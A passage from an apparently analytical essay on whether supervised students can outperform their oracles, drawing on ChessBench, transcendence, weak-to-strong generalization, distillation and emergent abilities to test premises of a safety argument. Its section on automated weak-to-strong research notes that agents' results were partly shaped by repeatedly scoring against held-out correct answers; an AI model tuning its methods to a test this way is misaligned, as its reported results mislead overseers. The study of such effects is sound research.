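The policy improvement theorem doesn't undermine Premise 2 for the ChessBench experiment, which inspired the premise. The main ChessBench students trained on action-values, but Ruoss and colleagues define the oracle's move as the legal move with the highest action-value. In the example, such an oracle would already have played Right. A student that learned every value perfectly would choose the same moves as one that copied every action perfectly, apart from ties, and both would stop at the oracle's rating of about 2711.

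(Strictly, the theorem is about the results of the oracle's own later play, whereas Stockfish's labels are estimates from a search that assumes strong play by both sides. This makes no difference to the conclusion, since the oracle already acts on those estimates.)

The group also trained students on a third kind of label, state-values, which rate a whole position instead of a move. Such a student rates the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Whether a perfect student could outplay its oracle depends on what we count as the oracle. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each position to produce these labels, so a perfect student would in effect have a 50-millisecond judgement of each of the roughly 30 positions one move ahead. It should play better than Stockfish with only 50 milliseconds for the whole decision, but it would be no better than the tournament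 oracle, which spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move.

All three kinds of label therefore lead to about the same ceiling in ChessBench, but the students fell short of it by different amounts. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter student on each kind and had each pair of students play 200 games. They did this twice, once with labels from the same number of games and once with 40 million labels for each student. The ratings below are relative to the behaviour-cloning student.

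| Label | Same number of games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | +257 | +264 |
| Best action (behaviour cloning) | 0 | 0 |

The margins of error are between 22 and 31 points. A game yields about 30 times as many action-values as positions, which explains why the action-value student led by so much in the first comparison. When the students train on equal numbers of labels, the action-value student no longer leads the state-value student, but both still score about 250 points higher than the student that learned only actions.

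Ruoss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the action labels contain less information than the values, because they record only which move ranked highest. They suspect that training on the oracle's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

Another of their results fits the hypothesis. When trained on one million games, the state-value student and the behaviour-cloning student chose Stockfish's move almost equally often (58.5% and 56.7% of the time), but the state-value student scored 77.5% on puzzles and the behaviour-cloning student 65.7%. The value-trained student may not make many fewer errors, but its errors seem to be less serious. A label that gives only the best move treats a reply that is almost as good and one that loses the queen as equally wrong, so when a student is unsure of the best move, its training does little to help it avoid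 a blunder.

For Premise 2, this means that a developer could add 250 points to a student's rating by changing the labels, without using a stronger oracle. In ChessBench, the gain brought the student closer to the oracle's strength, which did not change. If an oracle did not act on its own best estimates, the same change could make the student stronger than the oracle.

### Labelled facts

Some labels come from measurements rather than from a player or expert. For example, a developer can train a weather forecasting model on past weather, with the conditions at one time as the input and the conditions some hours later as the label. People can collect these labels without knowing how to forecast.

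The result about cross-entropy still applies, but p is now the distribution of what actually happens. If it rains after 30% of the mornings that look like this one, the student with the lowest loss will give rain a probability of 30%, which is the best forecast anyone could make from the same information. Because minimizing the loss now moves the student toward the true probabilities instead of toward an oracle's mistakes, as it does in behaviour cloning, the student can become more accurate than every existing forecaster.

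*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a model trained on four decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. GenCast was more accurate than the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the leading conventional system of its kind, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

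The student's accuracy is limited by the reanalysis, which is not perfectly accurate. The student will learn any consistent error in it, just as the chess student learns Stockfish's errors. But a reconstruction made after the event can be far more accurate than any forecast made before it, so the student has a lot of room to improve on the old forecasters.

Protein structure prediction works in a similar way. The input is a protein's amino acid sequence, and the label is the folded shape that laboratories have measured, often after months of work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a blind test held in 2020. The median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold and 2.8 ångströms for the next best system. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) AlphaFold surpassed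 every other way of predicting a structure from the sequence, but not the laboratory measurements that served as its oracle.

Neither system had an unknown capability as defined here, because its developers were aiming for the capability it gained. But both show that a supervised student can do something no earlier system could while staying below its ceiling. Reassurance that a student has no new capabilities would therefore have to come from comparing it with earlier systems rather than with its ceiling.

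Labels that record real outcomes can still depend on the skill of the people who produced them. Networks from the Leela project learn to predict the results of chess games, but who wins from a given position depends on who is playing, whereas a storm develops the same way whoever is forecasting it. A student trained on the results of games between club players learns how well club players do from each position, so the results are value labels for the club players' policy. Picking moves by those values could make the student somewhat better than the club players, but it would not learn the result with perfect play.

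### Oracles that see more than the student

Besides hindsight, an oracle can have information about the present that its student doesn't. For example, developers often train a robot's controller in simulation by first training a teacher that can access the full state of the simulated world. They then train a student to copy the teacher using only camera images.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, explain why this can leave a gap that more data cannot close. Suppose two situations look identical to the student, but the teacher can tell them apart and goes left in one and right in the other. If both are equally common, the student minimizes its loss by going each way half the time. Its log-loss cannot fall below 0.69, and it goes the wrong way in half of the cases. There is no such gap if the student's observations determine everything the teacher bases its actions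 on.

Their example is an agent crossing a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, so it can head for the goal without turning to look. The student sees only the three cells in front of it and would need to turn to see the others, but the teacher never demonstrates this. A student that copies a better-informed oracle can therefore perform worse than its own observations allow. Mammadov and colleagues responded by training the teacher to act only on information that the student's observations also contain. In simulation, students of these restricted teachers outperformed students trained with strong existing methods.

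ChessBench has a mild version of this problem. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the student cannot see which positions have already occurred. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that resets a move's estimated chance of winning to 50% if it would complete the repetition, but the student still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. Stockfish's search is a different kind of advantage because everything it finds follows from the rules and the position on the board, so in principle a large enough network could learn to give the same answers.

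A forecaster and a robot that copies a better-informed teacher both perform worse than their oracles, because neither can recover information missing from its inputs. The forecaster spreads its probabilities over the possible outcomes, which is correct when it cannot know which will occur. The robot likewise spreads its probabilities over the actions its teacher might take, but going left or right at random may be much worse than stopping to look.

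### The oracle that the premises need

Premise 1, that the method needs an oracle that can already do the task, is true if the oracle is a performer, such as Stockfish, which chooses a move from the same position the student sees. But labels can also come from measurement. A rain gauge measures rain without forecasting it, and a laboratory can measure a protein's shape without predicting it from the sequence. For such tasks, developers only need a way to find out the right answer eventually, and they may have one long before anyone can do the task.

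Premise 2 requires the student either to copy the oracle's actions closely or to learn values that the oracle already acts on, so an oracle that performs the task is not enough by itself. ChessBench meets this requirement because of how it defines the oracle's move. A human expert who judges better than they usually act would not meet it if the labels recorded their judgements. If the oracle is a measurement, the premise is true but offers little reassurance, since hardly anyone would expect a weather forecast to be more accurate than a measurement of the weather.

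Premise 4 requires an oracle whose performance at the task people have been able to observe. Chess engines meet this requirement because people have decades of their games. People know what a rain gauge can do, but they can't infer from that how good a forecast could become, and the forecasting ability is what would be new. The "strong oracle" in the impact statement therefore has to be a system that already performs the task, under much the same conditions as the student, and acts on the best information it has.

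## How a student can beat its oracle

A student that learns accurate values can outplay an oracle whose moves don't follow its own evaluations. But students have also beaten their oracles after learning only from the oracles' answers. The student's advantage in the known cases ranges from nothing to about 500 Elo, and each case depends on a property of the oracle or the student that a developer can check in advance.

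### Removing random errors

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a student scores higher than every expert whose data it trained on. They prove in Proposition 1 that a student can't do this if it samples its answers from the distribution it has learned. To get around this, they keep the training the same and change how the trained student picks an answer.

A trained network gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. As τ approaches 0, the most likely move gets all the probability.

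Suppose a position has ten legal moves, only one of them good. An expert knows the good move but picks a legal move at random 60% of the time. A random pick is good one time in ten, so the expert plays the good move with probability 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and each of the nine bad moves with probability 0.06. A student that has learned these probabilities perfectly also plays the good move 46% of the time when it samples at temperature τ = 1. It plays the good move 87% of the time at τ = 0.5, and every time if it always chooses the most likely move.

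Now suppose the expert makes the same mistake 60% of the time, perhaps by taking a pawn that is a trap, and plays the good move otherwise. A student that samples from the expert's move probabilities plays the good move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 reduces this to 31%, and always choosing the most likely move reduces it to zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the student worse than its oracle, although the oracle's error rate is almost the same as before.

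Three of the propositions of Zhang and colleagues make this precise, on the assumption that the student has unlimited data.

By Proposition 2, the student beats the best expert at every temperature below some level if and only if always choosing the most likely answer does too. As the temperature τ approaches 0, the student's average reward approaches what it would earn by always choosing that answer. So if this limit is above the best expert's reward, the student's average reward is also above it at all low enough temperatures.

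Proposition 3 covers a single expert who guesses at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. If there are n possible answers and only one is right, the expert gives the right answer with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/n and each wrong answer with probability ρ/n. The right answer is therefore the most likely one for any ρ below 1, even if the expert guesses 99% of the time.

Proposition 4 covers k specialists, each perfect in one area and random everywhere else. On any input, one specialist answers correctly and the others answer at random, so the average of their distributions matches that of a single expert with ρ = 1 − 1/k. The student can then beat every specialist if the test covers at least two areas.

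Unlimited data matters here because the right answer has only a small lead. With ten possible answers and 100 specialists, the right answer has probability 0.109 and each wrong one 0.099. In 1,000 labels for the same position, the right answer would get about 109 votes and each wrong one about 99, give or take about 10, so one of the nine wrong answers would often come out ahead. A real student sees most positions only once and has to pool votes from positions it treats as similar.

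Zhang and colleagues call this process a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. In a plain-language account of the work, they describe a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium full of weak players shouts loudest. Most of these players will miss something during the game, but they seldom all miss the same thing at once.

### The ChessFormer results

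To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers, which they named ChessFormer, on Lichess games from 2023. Each model saw only games between players rated below a chosen limit. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish at three weakened levels.

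With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The first model's gain of 500 points gives it an expected score of about 95% against the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing. Maia 1, an older network, imitates players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500, according to Zhang and colleagues.

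Much of the improvement came from a minority of positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, the group compared its near-zero-temperature moves with moves sampled at τ = 1 in the same positions. Stockfish estimated that the near-zero-temperature moves gave winning chances 2.15 percentage points higher on average, and more than 5 points higher in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder.

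Zhang and colleagues think the third model gained nothing because its data was not diverse enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes scattered mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of a player rated 2000. To check, they measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the data from the weakest players and least in the data that included ratings up to 1500.

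This is suggestive, but it rests on three data sets, and the positions that recur often are mostly openings and endgames. A wide spread of moves can also mean that a position has several good moves. Alternatively, all three models may have ended up near 1500 because a network of this size can't play much better from the written moves alone. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations.

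The size of the gain is also uncertain. The players earned their ratings against other people, whereas the group rated Stockfish's levels through games against Maia bots and then rated ChessFormer through games against Stockfish. Ratings against people and against bots can differ by hundreds of points, as they did for the largest ChessBench student on Lichess. That student's rating was lower against bots, and if ChessFormer's is too, its gain is larger than it looks.

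The diversity condition has support outside chess. In a small artificial test, Zhang and colleagues had five simulated experts label data, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. The student beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

For the safety argument, it matters whether the student improves by removing errors or by finding new solutions. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can "produce novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Many of the players already make each move that wins the vote. In the ChessFormer case, the result was a player rated 1500, a rating that many players already have.

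That reassurance is weaker for long tasks. Suppose a task requires getting 40 steps right, and an expert gets each one right 95% of the time. The expert would complete the task about 13% of the time. A student that removed all the random errors would complete it every time, even though the expert could already do each step. If the expert's success rate on each step were lower, the student might be the first system anyone had seen finish the task.

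### Combining what several experts know

A vote works when everyone attempts the same questions and makes different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a student can do better than any of its sources.

In skill selection, experts write mostly about what they know. Imagine an opening specialist and an endgame specialist, each always right in one half of the game and always wrong in the other, so that both score 50%. If they label every position equally often, a student that samples its answers also scores 50%, as Proposition 1 says. If each supplies 90% of the labels in their own half, the student is right 90% of the time, with no need to lower the temperature. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a sampling student can beat both only if

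E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on an input, g is the probability that the label for that input came from that expert, and E is the average over test inputs. In other words, the expert who is better on an input must also tend to be the one who labels it.

In skill generalization, no expert knows the answer, but the student can work it out by combining what different experts know. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital.

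The group tested all three using invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the language models they trained could not already have learned them. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs based on their own partly wrong beliefs, and the student trained on those paragraphs.

| Mode | What the experts knew | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 100 experts, each knowing 20% of the facts, with independent errors | Over 80% |
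| Selection | Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote more about those | Nearly 100% with enough experts |
| Generalization | No expert knew both facts needed for the answer | 34%, compared with 20% from simple shortcuts |

The denoising result depended on low temperature. At τ = 1, the student's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. In the selection test, the student's accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

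Generalization was the hardest. A billion-parameter model reached 34% accuracy only after Abreu and colleagues added 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts. Rephrasing the single facts in various ways raised accuracy to 37%. When the student could write down the intermediate fact before answering, accuracy passed 60%. The group points out that this extra step turns the problem into selection, because each of the two facts is known to some expert.

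Some of these modes are a bigger problem for the argument than others. A student that selects well may know more than any individual expert, but some expert already knew each of its answers. Generalization comes closer to an unknown capability because its answers are new, and the weak results suggest that it doesn't come easily from imitation, at least for models of this size. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which presumably means gaining a skill that no expert has and that can't be made by combining their skills, so their experiments provide no evidence about how likely that is.

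### Drawing on what the student already knows

A student trained by a single weak oracle can also beat it if the student already knew something before training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied this case because of the problem of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. It used small models in place of the people.

They first trained a small language model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, and a much larger model, which had already trained on a huge amount of text, trained on those labels. For comparison, the group trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that has also studied the method, writes as

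PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "ceiling" means the score of the copy that trained on correct answers, not the limit in Premise 2. If the supervisor scores 60%, the copy scores 90%, and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0. The strictest form of Premise 2 therefore implies a PGR of 0 or less.

Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

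Results on chess puzzles fell in between. The models had to find the first move of Lichess puzzles, and the student trained on 50,000 that the supervisor had labelled. The PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and passed 40% only when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training in stages helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one.

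These students didn't learn their better chess from the supervisor. OpenAI had included chess games in their earlier training, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Some of the large models trained on a much weaker supervisor's labels solved fewer puzzles than they had without any puzzle training, so the labels had made them worse, even though they may still have beaten their oracle. A positive PGR can therefore mean that the labels drew out an ability the student already had, and it would be misleading to say that supervised training on the task created it.

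Later work supports this reading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student gained more where it differed more from its supervisor, which would be expected if it were adding knowledge the supervisor lacked. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. This would make a panel of language models a less diverse set of oracles than it appears, and voting cannot remove an error they all share.

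In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic let AI agents look for better ways to train a student with four billion parameters using a weak supervisor with half a billion. On a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, two human researchers spent a week adjusting known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days.

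The agents' methods rely heavily on the student's own knowledge. One method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, combines this with the student's predictions from before training, and trains the student on the result. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's answers before training were much worse. One of the best methods improved a much larger commercial model's score by half a point, which could have been chance.

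The 0.97 also depended partly on the correct answers. The students never trained on them, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the answers influenced which methods the agents kept. *Trust Functions (2026)* notes that students with weak supervisors still generally trail those trained on correct answers, and that confident wrong labels are especially harmful when the test examples differ from the training examples.

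### Errors the student fails to learn

Some students beat their oracles simply by failing to copy them exactly, so prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero. In several of their experiments, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen every example once. Supervisor errors that were harder to imitate did less harm.

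Several theoretical papers study this effect in models simple enough to analyse. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that stopping training early can let a student filter out part of its teacher's noise and reach a lower error than the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error around 0.0001. A general bound shows that the student's error can't shrink faster than the square of the teacher's in this setting, and under other conditions the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

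A student can beat a teacher of the same size. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the labels. Teacher and student have the same number of weights and are both trained to completion in the same way. The student can beat the teacher only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, the student learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that *Distillation Scaling Laws* found a similar pattern in language models, where adding labels from the teacher eventually made students worse.

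Zeinalpour and Najafi find that when the student has more capacity than the teacher, either the number of labels or the student's size can limit how much of the teacher's error gets filtered out, depending on which is scarcer. If the student's size is the limit, more labels help.

A student can beat its oracle this way even if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, because the oracle's errors can still vary irregularly from one input to the next. A student that cannot memorise every input has to treat similar ones alike, so it averages over these errors. If each of the oracle's estimates were off by about 4 percentage points, independently of the others, averaging over 16 similar positions would reduce the error to about 1 point.

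### Students that pass their teachers in distillation

In distillation, the teacher is normally the stronger system, so a student that outperforms its teacher is a more direct challenge to Premise 2. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) reports several such students.

The experiments used mixture-of-experts language models, in which only a few of many sub-networks handle each piece of text. The teacher was a copy of the model with more sub-networks switched on and further training, partly with reinforcement learning. The original model was the student. It wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities for each next word were the training signal.

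| Model | Teacher | Student, plain distillation | Student, with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

The scores are average percentages on mathematics tests. On code, students trained with extrapolation beat their teachers for three of the four models. Students trained with plain distillation never beat the teacher on either subject, though one equalled it on code.

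Extrapolation changes what the student aims for. Let p₀ be the probability that the student gave an answer before this training, and p_T the teacher's probability for it. The ideal student under the modified objective gives the answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × (p_T / p₀)^λ

With λ = 1 this is p_T, and the student copies the teacher. With λ above 1, the student moves from its old distribution toward the teacher's and past it. For example, if there are two possible answers, the old student gives the right one a probability of 40%, the teacher gives it 60%, and λ is 1.25, then the new student gives it about 65%. The method assumes that the difference between teacher and student is an improvement. If the teacher had given the right answer only 30%, the new student would give it about 28%.

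These results support the claim that plain imitation has a ceiling, and show that a modest change to the loss can raise a student above it. The gains were small, 2.1 points at most on mathematics, and the students were all language models with extensive earlier training. In principle, a developer could try something similar in chess by running one engine at two strengths and training a student to exaggerate the difference between them. This would still be supervised training on a single task, but it would no longer train the student to match its oracle.

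### One strong engine

Ruoss and colleagues trained their students from scratch with a single oracle, Stockfish. This setup removes most of the ways a student could outperform the oracle.

Stockfish makes few random errors that a vote could remove. Its answers may vary slightly between runs because the number of positions it can examine within the 50-millisecond limit varies. ChessBench also takes only one set of labels for each position, so the student has no repeated answers to compare. Stockfish's consistent errors, such as its failure to recognise some fortresses, are like the pawn-grabbing mistake in the earlier example, and they remain when the student chooses the most likely or highest-valued move.

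The students also have no second expert to learn from. The positions come from games between many people, but the students never see which moves those people played, so they can't combine human and engine knowledge. And because the students start with no knowledge of chess, the labels can't draw out anything they already know. The same labels could do that for a language model that had already read millions of chess games.

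A student might still beat its oracle by averaging over errors that vary from position to position. Stockfish's 50-millisecond estimates surely contain such errors, and they can be improved on, since the engine plays better when it can divide its time freely among the moves. A student might smooth out some of the noise in quiet positions, where a small change on the board makes a small difference to the result. Smoothing helps much less in tactical positions, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a losing one. Averaging over those two positions makes the estimate worse for both.

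A large gain from smoothing is less likely because ChessBench has about 57 labels for every parameter of the largest student. In linear regression, a student with the teacher's capacity and more labels than weights would reproduce the teacher exactly. That result does not carry over directly to a transformer, and this one probably cannot represent everything that Stockfish's search computes. It will therefore fail to reproduce some of the oracle's errors, but also much of what the oracle gets right. In the experiment, the student finished well below its oracle, so it clearly lost more by missing correct evaluations than it gained by avoiding errors.

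Premise 2 is therefore well supported for a student trained from scratch to match one strong, consistent engine. A much larger student might slightly outperform its oracle by smoothing, and no experiment has ruled that out. But the known gains of several hundred rating points came from students that learned from many weak and varied players. A developer who replaced Stockfish with many amateurs would have good reason to expect the student to beat them.

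## What counts as a single task

The worry about breadth is that training a student on chess might also give it abilities unrelated to chess, which is a separate concern from the student beating its oracle at chess. Premise 3 is that training on one task produces few unrelated abilities, but whether that is true depends heavily on what we count as one task.

### Predicting the next word

The hardest case for Premise 3 is the language model. During training, it reads a text from left to right and gives a probability to every possible next word. (The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If w_t is word number t, the loss for the text is

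−Σ_t log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Predicting the next word is formally a single supervised task, just as predicting Stockfish's evaluations is, because every example poses the same kind of question and is scored with the same loss. Yet models trained on it have learned to translate, do arithmetic and write programs.

Many different skills help with predicting the next word. "The French word for cheese is" usually continues with "fromage", "37 + 48 =" with "85", and a comment describing a function with the code for that function. Suppose a share s_k of the words in the training text depends mainly on skill k, and the average loss on those words is L_k. The overall loss is then Σ s_k L_k, so improving any skill reduces it.

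Chess is one of these skills. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Given the moves of a game in writing, it solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess. The largest ChessBench student did much better on both, but unlike the language model, it can't write an essay about the game.

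Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is dangerous, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the writers. He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did.

One of his examples involves hash functions, which turn any input into a string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash of a password takes a fraction of a second, but with a good hash function, the only practical way to recover the password from the hash is to guess. Suppose a web page lists a hash followed by the password that produced it, which is six random lower-case letters. The person who made the page started with the password and ran a program. The hash comes first in the text, so a language model would have to reverse the function to predict the password. If it can't, the best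 it can do is give each letter a probability of 1/26, for a total loss of about 19.5 over the six letters. A model that could reverse the function would have a loss close to zero.

Like the robot's better-informed teacher, the oracle here has information that the student lacks. But the hash in principle determines the password (barring rare coincidences), so a good enough student would learn to do something that no writer in its training data could do from the hash alone. Its answers would still never be better than its labels.

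Text also contains measurements. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the position of Mars nightly but never discovered the laws of its motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would have a lower loss if it knew those laws. In such entries, Brahe recorded a measurement, as the rain gauge does, rather than computing an answer, as Stockfish does.

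However, a low loss may require an ability that training never produces. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. A network with half of the machinery needed to reverse a good hash function predicts the password no better than one that guesses, so training does not reinforce that half. The loss would probably stay at 19.5 however long training went on. Yudkowsky accepts this for a similar example, a list of large numbers followed by their prime factors, which he says GPT obviously won't learn to predict.

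In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky explains that he was answering people who think imitation can't make a model smarter than the text it imitates. One commenter objected that there is no reason to expect networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, to become such extraordinary predictors. The Brahe example has the same weakness. According to a note on it, language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

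The argument and the objection are compatible. The loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the writers, so that level is not a guaranteed ceiling. But the abilities a network acquires depend on what it can learn in small steps from its data, and we can't infer that from the loss alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that calling a model a next-token predictor describes it at only one level. The phrase describes what training rewarded, but not what the model learned in order to do it.

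Translation and simple arithmetic appeared in language models trained almost entirely on next-word prediction. If next-word prediction counts as a single task, Premise 3 is false. Today's models also go through other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, so next-word prediction doesn't explain everything they can do.

### Sudden abilities and unforeseen ones

Some of these abilities seemed to appear without warning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues identified many tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. They called these abilities emergent. Part of their definition, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026),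 is that nobody could have predicted such abilities directly by extrapolating from small models. In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues argued that this was a safety problem, because dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right, and its errors on different digits are independent. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A graph of correct answers stays near zero and then jumps, even though accuracy on each digit rose steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the jumps became smooth curves when Schaeffer and colleagues used measures such as the probability of each token. *Evidence of Phase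 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says they allowed that some jumps might be real.

A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), supports that concession. It concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and in networks' internal activity.

Chance also affects whether a network learns a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The two groups remained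 under a smooth measure of performance. The probability of being in the successful group rose gradually with network size, so someone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with ten differently seeded runs at each size and copies saved at many stages of training. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with changes in which earlier words the model's attention mechanism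 gave the most weight to. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could do most of what the later one could.

So abilities can appear suddenly, but as with strong play in the chess students, that doesn't make them unknown capabilities. Baherwani and colleagues chose their tests before the models could pass them. The smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend help developers forecast abilities they already test for, but can't reveal any others, because tracking the probability of the correct answer requires someone to have written the question and its answer.

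The randomness makes even the listed abilities harder to forecast. If 30% of training runs at a certain size produce an ability, a developer who does one trial run has a 70% chance of seeing no sign of it, and the next run may produce it.

### What makes a task narrow

Three features of the task separate chess from text prediction better than the number of losses, which is one for both. They are a fixed input format, a small set of possible outputs, and a skill that a student can master without modelling much else.

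| Task | Input | Output | What a student has to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chess moves (ChessBench) | 77 symbols for the position and one for the move | One of 128 ranges of winning chances | The rules of chess and the consequences of moves |
| Predicting protein structure | A chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid | A position in space for each part of the protein | How such chains fold |
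| Predicting the next word | Any text | Any word and, by repetition, any text | Whatever people write about |

Chess is one of the narrower tasks. A behaviour-cloning student has more possible outputs than one that predicts values, but still only 1,968, one for each move that could ever be legal. Neither student could write a computer program, whatever it had learned, because no sequence of its outputs is a program in any ordinary sense.

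Protein structure prediction falls between chess evaluation and language modelling in breadth. Its output can take far more forms than a chess evaluation, but each is still the shape of a protein. The skill may also be useful for related problems. For example, a network trained only on single chains might be some help in predicting how two proteins fit together. That unexpected ability would be only modestly broader than the trained one, though it could matter much more in medicine than an unexpected talent for a chess variant. The range of abilities that a language model gets from text would still be far wider.

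No single feature is enough to make a task narrow. A model that answers arbitrary written questions with only "yes" or "no" has two outputs, but to answer well it would need to know about everything from tax law to chemistry. A task can also look like language modelling and still be narrow, because what the data contain matters more than the form of the loss. The ChessFormer models of Zhang and colleagues predicted text, but only the records of chess games. They learned to play chess, and no one has reported that they learned anything else.

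The source of the labels matters too. Stockfish's evaluation follows almost entirely from the position on the board, so a student needs to model only chess to predict it. A student that predicts human moves can lower its loss by also inferring how strong the players are, whether they are short of time and which mistakes they are likely to make. With enough data, it might become good at estimating an unfamiliar player's rating from a few moves. That ability is slightly outside the trained task, and training on Stockfish's evaluations, as in ChessBench, does not reward it.

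A developer can see the input and output formats in the code before training starts. It is harder to judge how much else the student has to model, and this can change as the student improves, because the last reductions in loss may require modeling things that the first ones didn't. Premise 3 is safest when fixed rules determine the labels from the input, as in chess, because the student then has nothing more to learn about the outside world.

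### Look-ahead inside the network

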